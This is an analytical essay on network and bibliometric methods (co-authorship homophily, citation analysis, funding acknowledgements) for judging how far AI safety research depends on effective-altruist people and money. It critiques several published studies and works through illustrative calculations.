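The paper network avoids this problem because each point is a paper with its own label, and a tie means that two papers share an author. Its homophily is 71.2 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, chance would give about 52 percent and *r* is about 0.40. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a few "bridge" authors who connect the two literatures, but the built-in agreement between co-authors' labels would also produce such a gap. The paper network gives prolific authors extra weight, since a person with ten papers creates 45 ties. Still, 0.40 is probably the better guide to how far the two topics divide the people who write about them. Some division is to be expected, since people mostly write with others who work on the same topic.

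### Null models and bridges

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, each with 1,000 randomised versions. Label-shuffling keeps every tie and reassigns the labels at random. Across the ten ways to assign the two university labels in the five-author example, homophily averages 40 percent, and only the real assignment reaches 75 percent. Rewiring rearranges the ties but preserves how many each person has, like the stricter null model for the five authors. Homophily in the real network is far higher than under either null model (p well below 0.01). However, shuffling doesn't account for the built-in agreement, because it breaks the connection between an author's label and their papers.

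The null models are more revealing about bridges. The shortest path between two authors is the chain with the fewest ties, and an author's betweenness counts how many shortest paths between other people run through them. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007), a study of neuroscience conferences, gives the formula

*B*(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*,*t* | *v*) / σ(*s*,*t*)

The sum covers every pair of other authors *s* and *t*. The denominator is the number of shortest paths between them, and the numerator is the number of those paths that pass through *v*. Dietz can reach Ahmed and Brandt only through Costa, so Costa's betweenness is 2 and everyone else's is 0.

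Roytburg and Miller measured what share of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors passes through the people with the most ties. The top 1 percent, about 46 people, carry 58.0 percent of these paths, and the top 5 percent carry 88.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the figures are still 52.9 and 86.4 percent, so the concentration is mostly a property of the whole network. It is also common elsewhere. *Who is the best connected scientist?*, a study of several scientific co-authorship networks, found that for most authors the bulk of the paths to other scientists go through one or two collaborators.

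Comparing the real network with a randomly rewired one that keeps each person's number of ties gives a larger gap. In the real network, 58.0 percent of paths pass through the top 1 percent of authors, against 38.3 percent in the rewired one. This difference reflects how the network clusters, and doesn't need a divide between safety and ethics to explain it.

Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and measured again. They write that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models, and they call the exchange between the fields fragile. Their table of results points the other way:

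| Authors removed | Cross-group paths through the top 5% | With shuffled labels | With rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled one and 59 in the rewired one. The share carried by the top 1 percent drops to zero once 100 authors are removed, but this also happens in both null models. The abstract mistakenly attributes more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to "5% of papers", although the table's figures are for authors, and the published version kept this wording.

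The last test measures the share of author pairs who are within a given number of co-authorship steps of each other. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. In the appendix, the figure at that distance is 23.6 percent for safety–safety pairs but only 15.0 percent for ethics–ethics pairs, which is lower than the cross-group figure. At seven steps, the cross-group share (33.8 percent) no longer differs significantly from the average of the two within-group shares (34.8 percent).

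The chance figure of 21.5 percent is also puzzling. Shuffling labels doesn't change how close people are, so this figure should equal the average over all pairs in the two groups. If the split between safety and ethics authors is roughly even, the three reported percentages average to between 17 and 19 percent. An average of 21.5 percent would require about five safety authors for every ethics author. The shuffled versions probably included people left out of the real comparison, such as the mixed authors. If so, the chance figure and the real one don't measure the same thing.

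Some separation between the fields remains despite all this, and the paper network is the best evidence for it. But the study measures topics. Roytburg and Miller write in their background section that effective altruism heavily influenced the safety field, but they don't use their data to test this. High homophily among safety authors would look the same if each had come to the subject alone and then found colleagues.

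### Two hundred papers from the canon

*What holds AI safety together?* covers only the safety field. Anna Thieser and her colleagues, PhD students in social science at Columbia, posted it on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, and asked readers to check their data. They wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so they chose papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and following discussions on social media and forums. They then checked the result against four reading lists, from LessWrong, Russell's center at Berkeley, a Harvard course by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The corpus has 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

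More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single component, which the students take to suggest a densely connected community. This rules out a field made up of isolated groups, but most fields look similar. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2011) describes one giant component as normal from a field's very early stages, apart from a small fraction of authors who never collaborate. The largest component contained 91 percent of authors in the neuroscience study and 280 of 291 in Pepe and Rodriguez's research centre. The share can be lower, and *Twenty Years of Network Science* (2020) puts it at 63 percent for network science. A hand-picked canon should have a high share, since searching the publications of prominent researchers turns up papers that share authors.

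A single paper with one well-connected colleague can place a researcher in the giant component. Membership therefore doesn't distinguish between a researcher who has spent a decade among people from the EA world and one who wrote with one of them once, after forming a view. Because of the giant component, two authors in this field will almost never lack a path between them, which would be the simplest network evidence of independence.

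The students also found that fewer than 10 percent of the authors list different affiliations on different papers, yet these people make up over 60 percent of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Betweenness measures how much an author connects others in the network. Most of the authors with changing affiliations moved between academia and industry in mid-career. The students infer from this that AI safety resembles a "trading zone" where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while keeping their autonomy.

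An author with only one paper in the corpus has a betweenness of exactly zero, because their co-authors are all tied to one another and no shortest path between other people needs to pass through that author. Having different affiliations on different papers requires at least two papers, so the comparison is partly between people who appear once and people who appear several times. The students' figures support this explanation. If a quarter of the 1,815 authors, about 450, were above the 75th percentile, the 60 percent of them with several affiliations would be about 270 people, but fewer than 182 people in the whole corpus have several affiliations. At most about 300 authors can therefore be above the 75th percentile, which would happen if more than three-quarters of all authors were tied at zero. A fairer test would compare people with and without several affiliations who have the same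 number of papers.

To stop papers with long author lists from swamping the network, the students weighted each tie by 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors, and called this Newman's weighting. Pepe and Rodriguez used a version of Newman's formula, 1/(*n* − 1), that gives every author a total weight of 1 from each paper. With the square root, long author lists still count for a lot, since an author gets a total of 1.4 from a three-person paper and 10 from a 101-person paper.

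### Insular labs and an assortativity of 0.087

Another network links institutions whose staff have written a paper together. The weight of a link is ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from the two institutions, so five authors from each count for more than nine from one and one from the other. Elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that rises when an institution's partners are themselves well connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers in the corpus but rank much lower on this measure, which the students interpret as a sign that these companies are more insular.

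They then grouped institutions by sector, such as universities, companies and non-profits, and found an assortativity coefficient of 0.087. This means the excess of same-sector ties over chance was 8.7 percent of the maximum possible. If 40 percent of ties would be same-sector by chance, for example, the actual share would be 0.4 + 0.087 × 0.6, or about 45 percent. Institutions in this corpus choose partners from other sectors almost as often as they would at random.

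The Columbia figure groups institutions by sector, while the 0.66 from Roytburg and Miller groups individuals by the subject of their papers, so comparing the two doesn't show that the field is closed in one study and open in the other. A network of institutions also omits collaboration within an institution. A paper with forty authors who all work at Anthropic adds no tie, so the coefficient leaves out the most insular research.

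Sector is a poor guide to a researcher's ties to effective altruism (EA). Russell's center is part of a university and receives money from Open Philanthropy, while a non-profit may have no connection to the movement. The coefficient for sector could therefore be near zero while the one for EA ties is very high, if EA-linked academics write mostly with EA-linked colleagues in companies and non-profits.

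One reader thought that 200 papers was a small sample, noting that MATS, a non-profit fellowship programme, had alone contributed to about 185. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities look so central. The students accepted that this could be an artefact, because fellows may list the university where they are doing a degree. They promised to check how many of the authors with several affiliations are mentors or former fellows. Missing affiliations matter more than sample size for measuring independence, because donors close to EA pay for much of the field's training, and a fellow whose paper names only a university would look like an academic with no connection to the movement.

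Several readers wanted a bigger and less selective corpus. The students agreed that this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually, but they feared that selecting papers by keyword would distort the picture of a fragmented field. Roytburg and Miller's results with a two-stage filter suggest the fear is reasonable. Another reader objected that the corpus implicitly included whatever the four reading lists treat as canon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, has about 5,000 citing papers, far more than the 200. Thieser answered that every sample of this kind "is opinionated", said this was why they had asked for feedback, and invited suggestions for balancing it.

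The same reader had suggested a citation network. Thieser replied that the group had considered one but had found no convincing way to weight citations by age in such a fast-moving field, and that citations are more ambiguous than shared bylines. She added that the group was interested in the structure of collaboration rather than influence. Citing the study as evidence about influence therefore goes beyond its intended purpose.

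One reader found it natural that Anthropic appears close to Oxford in the drawing, since the company is close to the effective altruism movement, and that DeepMind appears near Berkeley. Thieser thought that alliances between labs and their preferred universities deserved more attention. Positions in a drawing are weak evidence, though, because the layout depends on the corpus and the software. The group also has no comparison field yet, so nobody can say whether the pattern is specific to AI safety.

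### How to relabel the network

You could test whether people with EA ties write mainly with one another by relabeling an existing co-authorship network according to those ties. Roytburg and Miller's data are a practical starting point because they are public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of labs would help add preprints that conference proceedings miss.

Researchers should define "EA tie" before looking at the results. It could mean a grant from an EA-linked funder, a job at an organisation that depends on such grants, a place on a fellowship, or a public statement of belonging to the movement. Each of these should be a separate label with its own coefficient. Pepe and Rodriguez calculated separate coefficients for four characteristics of the same 291 people. For 2007 they found 0.54 for university, 0.47 for department, 0.37 for country of origin and 0.18 for academic rank. With EA ties,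 the coefficient might likewise be high for employers and low for grants, and a single overall figure would hide that difference.

Pepe and Rodriguez gathered this information by hand from web pages, directories and CVs, and recorded changes of job. Doing the same for 4,564 people would take a long time, but homophily and *r* depend only on the ties and the people they connect, so you can draw a random sample of ties and label the two people on each. With 1,000 independent ties and a homophily of 70 percent, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling no more than one tie from each paper keeps the ties roughly independent.

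Affiliation and grant data should come from the papers themselves where possible. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) used PDFs from two big conferences because publication databases miss articles and omit information. Funding acknowledgements would identify the grants, though they have limits too.

Each author's label must come from evidence that predates the paper creating the tie. Otherwise the built-in agreement between co-authors' labels returns in a worse form. *Off-Switches for Software Agents*, the invented paper by Ahmed, Brandt and Costa, thanks Open Philanthropy. If that acknowledgement gave all three authors an EA label, their three ties would all count as homophily, even if only Ahmed had ever held a grant. For a paper from early 2024, the analyst should label each author using their CV and other papers up to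 2023.

For many people, there will be no evidence for or against an EA tie. Counting them as having no tie would treat missing information as independence, and dropping them would over-represent people with detailed CVs. Studies should calculate the coefficient both ways and publish both results. The meaning of Roytburg and Miller's 83.1 percent would be clearer if they had done this with their mixed authors.

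Suppose that, of 1,000 sampled co-authorship ties, 300 join two people with EA ties, 400 join two people without them, and 300 join one of each. Homophily, the share of ties within a group, is 70 percent. People with EA ties account for 45 percent of the ends of these ties, so chance would give 50.5 percent, and *r* is 0.39. If EA ties are rarer and the counts are 50, 850 and 100, homophily rises to 90 percent, but chance alone would give 82 percent, and *r* is 0.44. Homophily differs by 20 percentage points between the two samples while *r* differs by only 0.05, which is a good reason not to report homophily alone.

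A coefficient of 0.4 would still need to be compared with a proper null model, because people with EA ties probably cluster in certain topics, such as alignment. For example, a network could consist of two topics with equal numbers of co-authorship ties and no collaboration between them, where 80 percent of researchers in one topic and 10 percent in the other have EA ties. If people choose co-authors within each topic regardless of EA ties, homophily is 68 percent in the first topic, 82 percent in the second and 75 percent overall, and *r* is 0.49. This would be highly significant in a test that shuffles EA labels across the whole network. Shuffling labels only within each topic would give an expected homophily of 75 percent, and the effect would disappear. Year of entry and number of papers need the same treatment, since newcomers and prolific authors may differ in both their funding and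 their collaborators.

To test whether concern about AI risk spread through co-authorship, an analyst could compare concerned researchers with unconcerned ones who worked on the same topics in the same years. For each concerned researcher, the analyst would find the earliest public statement of concern and count the co-authorship ties separating them from the nearest member of the EA circle before that date. The same cut-off date would apply to the comparison group. If the concerned researchers were no closer to the circle than the others, the claim that concern spread through co-authorship would lose much of its support. If they were closer, the circle might have persuaded them, or they might have sought it out because they were already concerned.

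## Citation links and the tracing of ideas

A researcher can take an idea from a book without meeting its author. Books convinced Tessari L'Allié before he had any grant, and Bengio describes one of Russell's as a turning point, but neither case would show up in a co-authorship network. Reference lists might capture such influence better, because they name and date works the authors knew of.

Both co-authorship studies nevertheless avoided citations. The Columbia students found them too ambiguous, and Roytburg and Miller describe citation data as noisy and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work. They also count the direction of citations as a difficulty, but direction is the main advantage of using citations to trace where ideas came from.

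### Four ways to read a bibliography

In the invented example, *Off-Switches for Software Agents*, the 2024 paper by Ahmed, Brandt and Costa, cites a 1960 essay on runaway machines and a 2019 survey of AI safety. The survey cites a 2014 book on superintelligence, and the book cites the essay. Eklund's paper, from later in 2024, cites both *Off-Switches* and the survey.

Direct citation, the simplest method, follows a paper's references backwards. One step from *Off-Switches* leads to the essay and the survey, and a second leads to the book. This produces a list of possible sources but doesn't show which ones mattered to Ahmed. The book may have mattered most, if people who never opened it learned its argument from the survey.

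Co-citation links two works when a later paper cites both. According to *Objectives of platform research* (2022), Small introduced the method in 1973 on the idea that works often cited together are probably related in meaning. *Off-Switches* cites the essay and the survey, so their co-citation count is 1. *Frozen Footprints* (2008) describes a version that corrects for how often each work is cited. If 400 papers cite the essay, 100 cite the survey and 20 cite both, the score is 20/√(400 × 100), or 0.1. In this example, the survey doesn't cite the essay, and its authors may never have read it. Co-citation is almost useless for finding an origin because the link comes from papers other people wrote years later.

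Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same works. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) gives the formula

ω = |*R*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ| / √(|*R*ᵢ| × |*R*ⱼ|)

where *R*ᵢ is the set of references in paper *i*. *Off-Switches* has 32 references. If Eklund's paper has 18, and the two lists share 6, the coupling is 6/√576, or 0.25. The measure rests on the authors' own choice of references, and it works for new papers that nobody has cited yet. Strong coupling suggests that two researchers drew on the same evidence, which could give them the same errors even if they have never met. It doesn't show that one influenced the other, or which of the shared works persuaded them.

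Main-path analysis identifies the most travelled route through a whole citation network. The analyst lists every route from the oldest work to the newest and counts how many use each citation. Three routes lead from the 1960 essay to Eklund's paper. One goes through the book, the survey and *Off-Switches*, another through the book and the survey, and the shortest through *Off-Switches* alone.

| Citation | Routes that use it |
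|---|---|
| The book cites the essay | 2 |
| The survey cites the book | 2 |
| *Off-Switches* cites the essay | 1 |
| *Off-Switches* cites the survey | 1 |
| Eklund cites the survey | 1 |
| Eklund cites *Off-Switches* | 2 |

In one common version, the main path is the route with the highest total. The longest route scores 7, against 5 and 3 for the others, so the main path runs through the 2014 book. If Ahmed had read the essay as a student in 2005 and worried ever since, the main path would still show her paper descending from a book that appeared nine years later. The starting point also depends on the corpus. If the analyst collects nothing from before 2010, the essay is left out and the path begins with the book.

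### What the existing studies trace

Kirchner and colleagues (2022) produced the earliest quantitative map of the alignment literature in *Researching Alignment Research*. They gathered papers, forum posts, books, newsletters and interviews, then concentrated on arXiv preprints and the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers post their work. They found rapid growth on both platforms between 2012 and 2022. An unsupervised analysis, which groups texts without preset categories, gave five clusters. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), these include theoretical foundations, the alignment of agents that act in an environment, and the alignment of tools such as classifiers and language models. The clusters describe subject matter, so they don't show who took an idea from whom.

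*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It applies bibliographic coupling to 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk from OpenAlex, an open index of research, and finds ten clusters that correspond to major risks. Five of the nine authors work at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, so much of the analysis comes from inside the field. Coupling links have no direction, and papers about existential risk are a poor source for finding out what their authors read before they took up the subject.

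*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tries to trace where research directions came from. It contains a table of 323 events, such as foundings, grants and publications, with a source for each. The table begins in 2005 with the opening of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that concern about AI risk started there, just as a main path starts with the oldest work in its corpus.

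No published study appears to trace the citations of researchers concerned about AI risk back to works linked to effective altruism. A team that classifies safety papers at the largest machine learning conferences lists citation network analysis as possible future work.

*Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (Cunningham and Greene, 2024) measures citation flow between groups of papers in explainable AI, a neighbouring field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. Cunningham and Greene built a citation network for each year, grouped papers that cite one another densely, and divided the number of citations between two groups by the number of possible pairs. In AI risk research, if 100 papers by concerned researchers made 60 citations to a list of 20 EA-linked works, the rate would be 60/2,000, or 3 percent. Cunningham and Greene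 then compared the observed flow with the flow they would predict from how similar the groups' content is and whom they both cite. They found limited transfer from foundational topics, such as the psychology of explanation, to current work.

The prediction is the useful part for AI safety, because a rate of 3 percent means little if other papers on the same topic would cite Bostrom about as often. As in the co-authorship test, only papers from before a researcher's first public statement of concern should count. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) cites a 2012 article and a 2014 book by Bostrom, along with *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. Those references show that Bengio's team knows the circle's work, but Bengio had already described his change of mind in 2023, so the references can't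 show what caused it.

### Measuring insularity by funder

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, developed measures that an analyst could adapt to philanthropic money. They took 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and used the acknowledgements to sort them into industry-funded, otherwise funded and unfunded. Their Citation Preference Ratio for a funding type *f* is

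CPR(*f*) = *C*(*f*) / *E*(*f*)

*C*(*f*) is the number of citations that papers of type *f* receive. *E*(*f*) is the number they would receive if citations were proportional to each type's share of all papers, so it equals the total number of citations multiplied by that share. If one paper in ten has industry funding and the corpus contains 1,000 citations, *E* for industry-funded papers is 100. If those papers receive 120 citations, the ratio *C*/*E* is 1.2.

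By 2021 the ratio for industry-funded papers had passed 1. This could reflect usefulness as much as deference, since industry produces widely cited tools such as Meta's PyTorch. The ratio pools citations from every kind of paper, so it measures popularity and can't detect a group of papers that mainly cite one another.

For insularity, Gnewuch and colleagues use another measure, Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence. They take the share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to other industry-funded papers, then subtract the average share of citations to industry-funded papers across all three funding types. The result is 2 percent, but the average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, which shrinks the difference. If industry-funded papers send 15 percent of their citations to industry-funded work and the other two types each send 12 percent, the average is 13 percent and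 the measure is 2. The gap between industry-funded papers and the rest is therefore about 3 percentage points.

Gnewuch and colleagues put "Greater Insularity" in their title and describe industry-funded papers in the abstract as "citing predominantly" one another, but in the discussion they call the 2 percent "moderate". They also report that publicly funded and unfunded papers each favour their own kind more strongly than industry-funded papers do, which makes industry-funded papers the least insular of the three by this measure. They claim that funding type accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation in citation counts, but they base this on a correlation of 0.133, which must be squared to give the share of variance, about 1.8 percent.

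The measure also doesn't separate the effect of funding from the effect of topic. Language processing and computer vision account for 58 percent of the industry-funded papers, so industry-funded authors would tend to cite one another even if they ignored funding. An AI safety version would have to compare papers on the same topic and add a new funding category. Gnewuch and colleagues count a funder as industry if it is neither public nor non-profit, so Open Philanthropy would probably be grouped with the European Union and the German Research Foundation as a non-industry funder.

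An analysis would also need to separate out self-citations and citations between friends. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that sorts a researcher's citations by whether they come from the researcher, a co-author, a colleague at the same institution or an outsider. By default, it also treats co-authors of co-authors as insiders. One of its scores counts only outsiders' citations, and another gives partial credit for the rest, using weights that Alam admits he has not calibrated. He regards an outsider's citation as better evidence of a work's reach. Outsiders' citations to EA-linked works would give both sides of the dispute over AI some support, since they would suggest that the ideas persuade people with no personal stake in the circle and also that the circle's influence extends well beyond its members.

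### What a citation is for

All of these counts weigh every citation equally. Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, sorted about two million citations between computer science papers by purpose.

| Purpose | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Broad but relevant context | 57.2% |
| Method | Use of a method, tool or dataset | 36.7% |
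| Result or comparison | Comparison with related results | 4.0% |
| Support | Evidence for a claim in the citing paper | 1.0% |
| Perfunctory | Weak or ceremonial mention | 1.0% |
| Contrast or criticism | Disagreement or correction | 0.2% |

If AI safety papers are similar, only about one citation in a hundred is used as evidence for a claim in the citing paper, so a count of references to Bostrom would consist mostly of background citations.

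The 1 percent is a rough figure. The language model GPT-4.1-mini labelled about 206,000 citations, and Gupta and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model matched GPT-4.1-mini's labels on 77.5 percent of test cases, but recognised only 88 of the 232 citations labelled as support. Gupta and colleagues also chose many of the citations from suspiciously dense parts of the network, because they were looking for citation cartels, groups of papers that inflate one another's counts. The labels were based on titles and abstracts, without the sentence in which the citation appears. The 1 percent for perfunctory mentions is especially doubtful because it is hard to tell from an abstract whether someone added a reference to please a reviewer.

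Reading the full text would help. *The backbone of science* (2026), a study of citation networks, used a language model to list the references in an article that fit a category, given the full text and the category's definition. The same procedure could identify the works that authors cite as reasons for taking catastrophic risk seriously, though it would find only the reasons they chose to give.

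Ideas also spread without citations once they are widely known. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* through a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others. A search for papers on the technique finds 25 on arXiv in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was already standard practice. Someone who uses it today may cite only a recent implementation, which leaves the safety researchers' influence unrecorded. Someone else may cite the 2017 paper for its algorithm without any interest in catastrophic risk.

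Forum posts are a larger gap. About half the respondents to a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues named the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post. Gnewuch and colleagues used Scopus, which covers journals and conferences. A researcher who became worried about AI risk by reading forum posts, then cited conference papers on the same theme, would appear to have got the idea from the papers. This error would hide EA influence in particular, because so much of that circle's argument happened on forums.

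### Wiener, Good and the older roots

The worry is much older than effective altruism. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces it to early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, warned that as machines grew more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer", a prediction he credited to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, but only if it stayed docile enough to tell us how to control it.

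Roytburg and Miller, by contrast, write that AI safety as a paradigm originates with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The two accounts are compatible if one is about the idea and the other is about the organised field, but they would give a main-path analysis different starting points.

Citations of Wiener or Good by concerned researchers confirm that the idea was available before effective altruism existed, but they are much weaker evidence of how any of those researchers came to hold it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses Good, and Russell's *Human Compatible* discusses Wiener, so a reader of either could pick up the older reference second-hand. An author who already holds the worry may also cite Wiener because a famous mathematician makes it look respectable.

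A citation of Wiener or Good may be only weak evidence that a researcher became concerned about AI risk without the EA circle. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of researchers who became concerned without the circle cite Wiener or Good, as do 20 percent of those who became concerned through it. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so a citation would raise the probability that a researcher became concerned without the circle from 50 to 60 percent.

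Publication dates would strengthen the evidence of independence. A researcher who discussed I. J. Good's argument in a 1990s paper can't have learned it from the effective altruism (EA) movement, which didn't exist yet. For later papers, an analyst could check whether the researcher cited Good before citing any EA-linked work. The analyst could also check whether the quotation has the same cuts or misprints as the version in Bostrom's book, which would suggest copying.

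Even a clear citation trail back to Good would only partly settle whether a researcher's views are independent. Someone who became worried after reading him in 1990 did not get that worry from effective altruism or its donors. But if Good also influenced Bostrom, the researcher and Bostrom share a source, so their views are not causally independent, and a mistake in Good's argument could have misled them both.

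## Funding acknowledgements and effective-altruist money

Critics of AI safety mostly argue about money, so funding acknowledgements bear on their argument more directly than bylines or reference lists. Counting acknowledgements shows how often a donor's name appears in a body of papers. It is less useful for estimating how much research the donor made possible, because a lot of philanthropic money passes through a fellowship or research centre first, and the authors thank the fellowship or centre.

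### Finding a funder's name

A search for every safety paper that Open Philanthropy helped fund needs to include abbreviations such as "Open Phil" and, for papers written after the organisation changed its name in November 2025, "Coefficient Giving". According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the new name reflects a "growing multidonor orientation", and the organisation directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Researchers who receive some of that money might thank the donor, Coefficient or both.

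A program then searches the papers for every name on the list. In the invented paper *Off-Switches for Software Agents*, "Open Philanthropy" might appear on the first page if Ahmed worked there, in an introduction that discusses one of its reports, and in the note at the end that mentions the grant. Only the note records a grant. Other matches refer to something else entirely. "Mila" could be Bengio's research institute in Montreal or a person's first name, and "Apollo" could be the safety organisation Apollo Research or the space programme.

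The last step is to read each match in context and label it as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Language models now do much of this reading. Even a correct label can mislead, since authors thank people for money and for comments in the same paragraph. If Ahmed thanks staff at Open Philanthropy for helpful discussions, that is an acknowledgement but not evidence of a grant.

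### A census of three conferences

The most useful count for the dispute over AI safety comes from a July 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

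The tracker's team then searched the full texts of about 2,300 of the safety papers for a hand-picked list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked the matches and separated affiliations from acknowledgements and mentions. The Long-Term Future Fund in the table is a smaller EA fund. The percentages after the first row are this report's calculations from the published counts.

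| What the tracker counted | Papers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |
| Safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder | about 600 | about 2,300 | 26% |
| Safety papers that credit Open Philanthropy | 120 | about 2,300 | 5% |
| Safety papers that credit the Long-Term Future Fund | 10 | about 2,300 | 0.4% |
| Safety papers that credit the Future of Life Institute | 8 | about 2,300 | 0.3% |
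| Linked safety papers, 2019 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Linked safety papers, 2026 | 150 | 954 | 16% |

About one in twenty safety papers credits Open Philanthropy, as does one in five of the 600 linked papers. This counts against any claim that EA's largest donor directly pays for most of the safety research at the big conferences. The overall share would be higher among papers that name a funder, since some authors have no grant and others forget to mention one. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of the papers named a funder, Open Philanthropy would appear in almost 9 percent of those.

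Five percent of papers also doesn't mean 5 percent of researchers, because an acknowledgement doesn't show which authors held the grant. Like Roytburg and Miller's corpus, the tracker selects papers by subject. Four topics make up 73 percent of its safety papers: interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), alignment training, adversarial robustness, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Researchers can work on any of these without worrying about extinction. The team wanted to score papers for their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this badly and that even human judgements can conflict.

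The fall from 56 to 16 percent starts from so few papers that one more linked paper in 2019 would have raised that year's share by 11 points. But the other published totals also suggest a decline. About 450 of the 600 linked papers date from 2019 to 2025, when the three conferences accepted 1,329 safety papers, so the average share in those years was about a third.

The early share was probably even higher. The team writes that the listed organisations publish more every year. If so, 2024 and 2025 each had at most 150 linked papers, the count for 2026. At least 150 of the 600 linked papers must then date from 2019 to 2023, which is roughly 70 percent of the 215 safety papers from those years. This estimate is rough because 600 is a rounded number and the 2026 count lacks NeurIPS, but it suggests that most of the early conference literature on AI safety came from the organisations and funders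 on the list.

Most of the growth in safety papers between 2019 and 2026 came from papers without these links, which rose from 4 to 804, while linked papers rose from 5 to 150. A field that depended on a small circle's money would probably have stayed close to that circle. But the same growth could have occurred if donors started the field and others joined later, or if researchers entered it because its techniques had become useful in commercial products. Alignment training, the second-largest topic with 457 papers, covers methods like those companies now use to tune their chatbots.

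### What counts as linked

The tracker's list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mila, so a paper linked to an organization on it is often not linked to EA. Of the 600 linked papers, 107 have a DeepMind affiliation, 74 an OpenAI one and 51 an Anthropic one. Between 107 and 232 of the papers (18 to 39 percent) therefore have an author from at least one of these companies, depending on how much the three groups overlap.

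Counting papers by lead organisation gives a different order, with MATS, the fellowship programme, first at 48, Mila next at 46 and DeepMind at 42. The rules favour non-profits because a company counts as the leader only if its own staff led the work, while a fellowship counts as the host even if its name appears only in the acknowledgements. The team also concedes that its classifier was lax with non-corporate organisations and credited Mila with some papers its members had only co-written or mentored.

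Grant records aren't enough to determine which organisations are EA-linked either. The genealogy of the field on LessWrong lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in March 2017, which was most of the $43.2 million the donor spent on technical safety that year. A rule that labels every past grantee as EA-linked would therefore include all 74 OpenAI papers, even those from 2026, when the grant was nine years old and tiny compared with the company's revenue.

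Investments raise a similar problem, and they never appear in acknowledgements. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would be reasonable to call DeepMind's papers EA-linked on that basis, and equally reasonable not to, since Thiel funded the company and not any particular paper.

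Based on the published totals, the share of these conference papers with EA-linked support could therefore be anywhere from about 5 percent, the share that credit Open Philanthropy, to 26 percent, the share with any link. This range excludes support that reached the authors without a listed name appearing in the paper.

### Money that passes through someone else

Funding is direct when a researcher or project receives the grant, and indirect when the donor pays an organisation that then employs, trains or equips the researcher. The tracker is an example of indirect funding. Its team thanks BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, for a Rapid Grant, which can be worth up to $20,000. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, over a third of the $71 million it has raised in total. The tracker's acknowledgements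 do not mention Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's former name.

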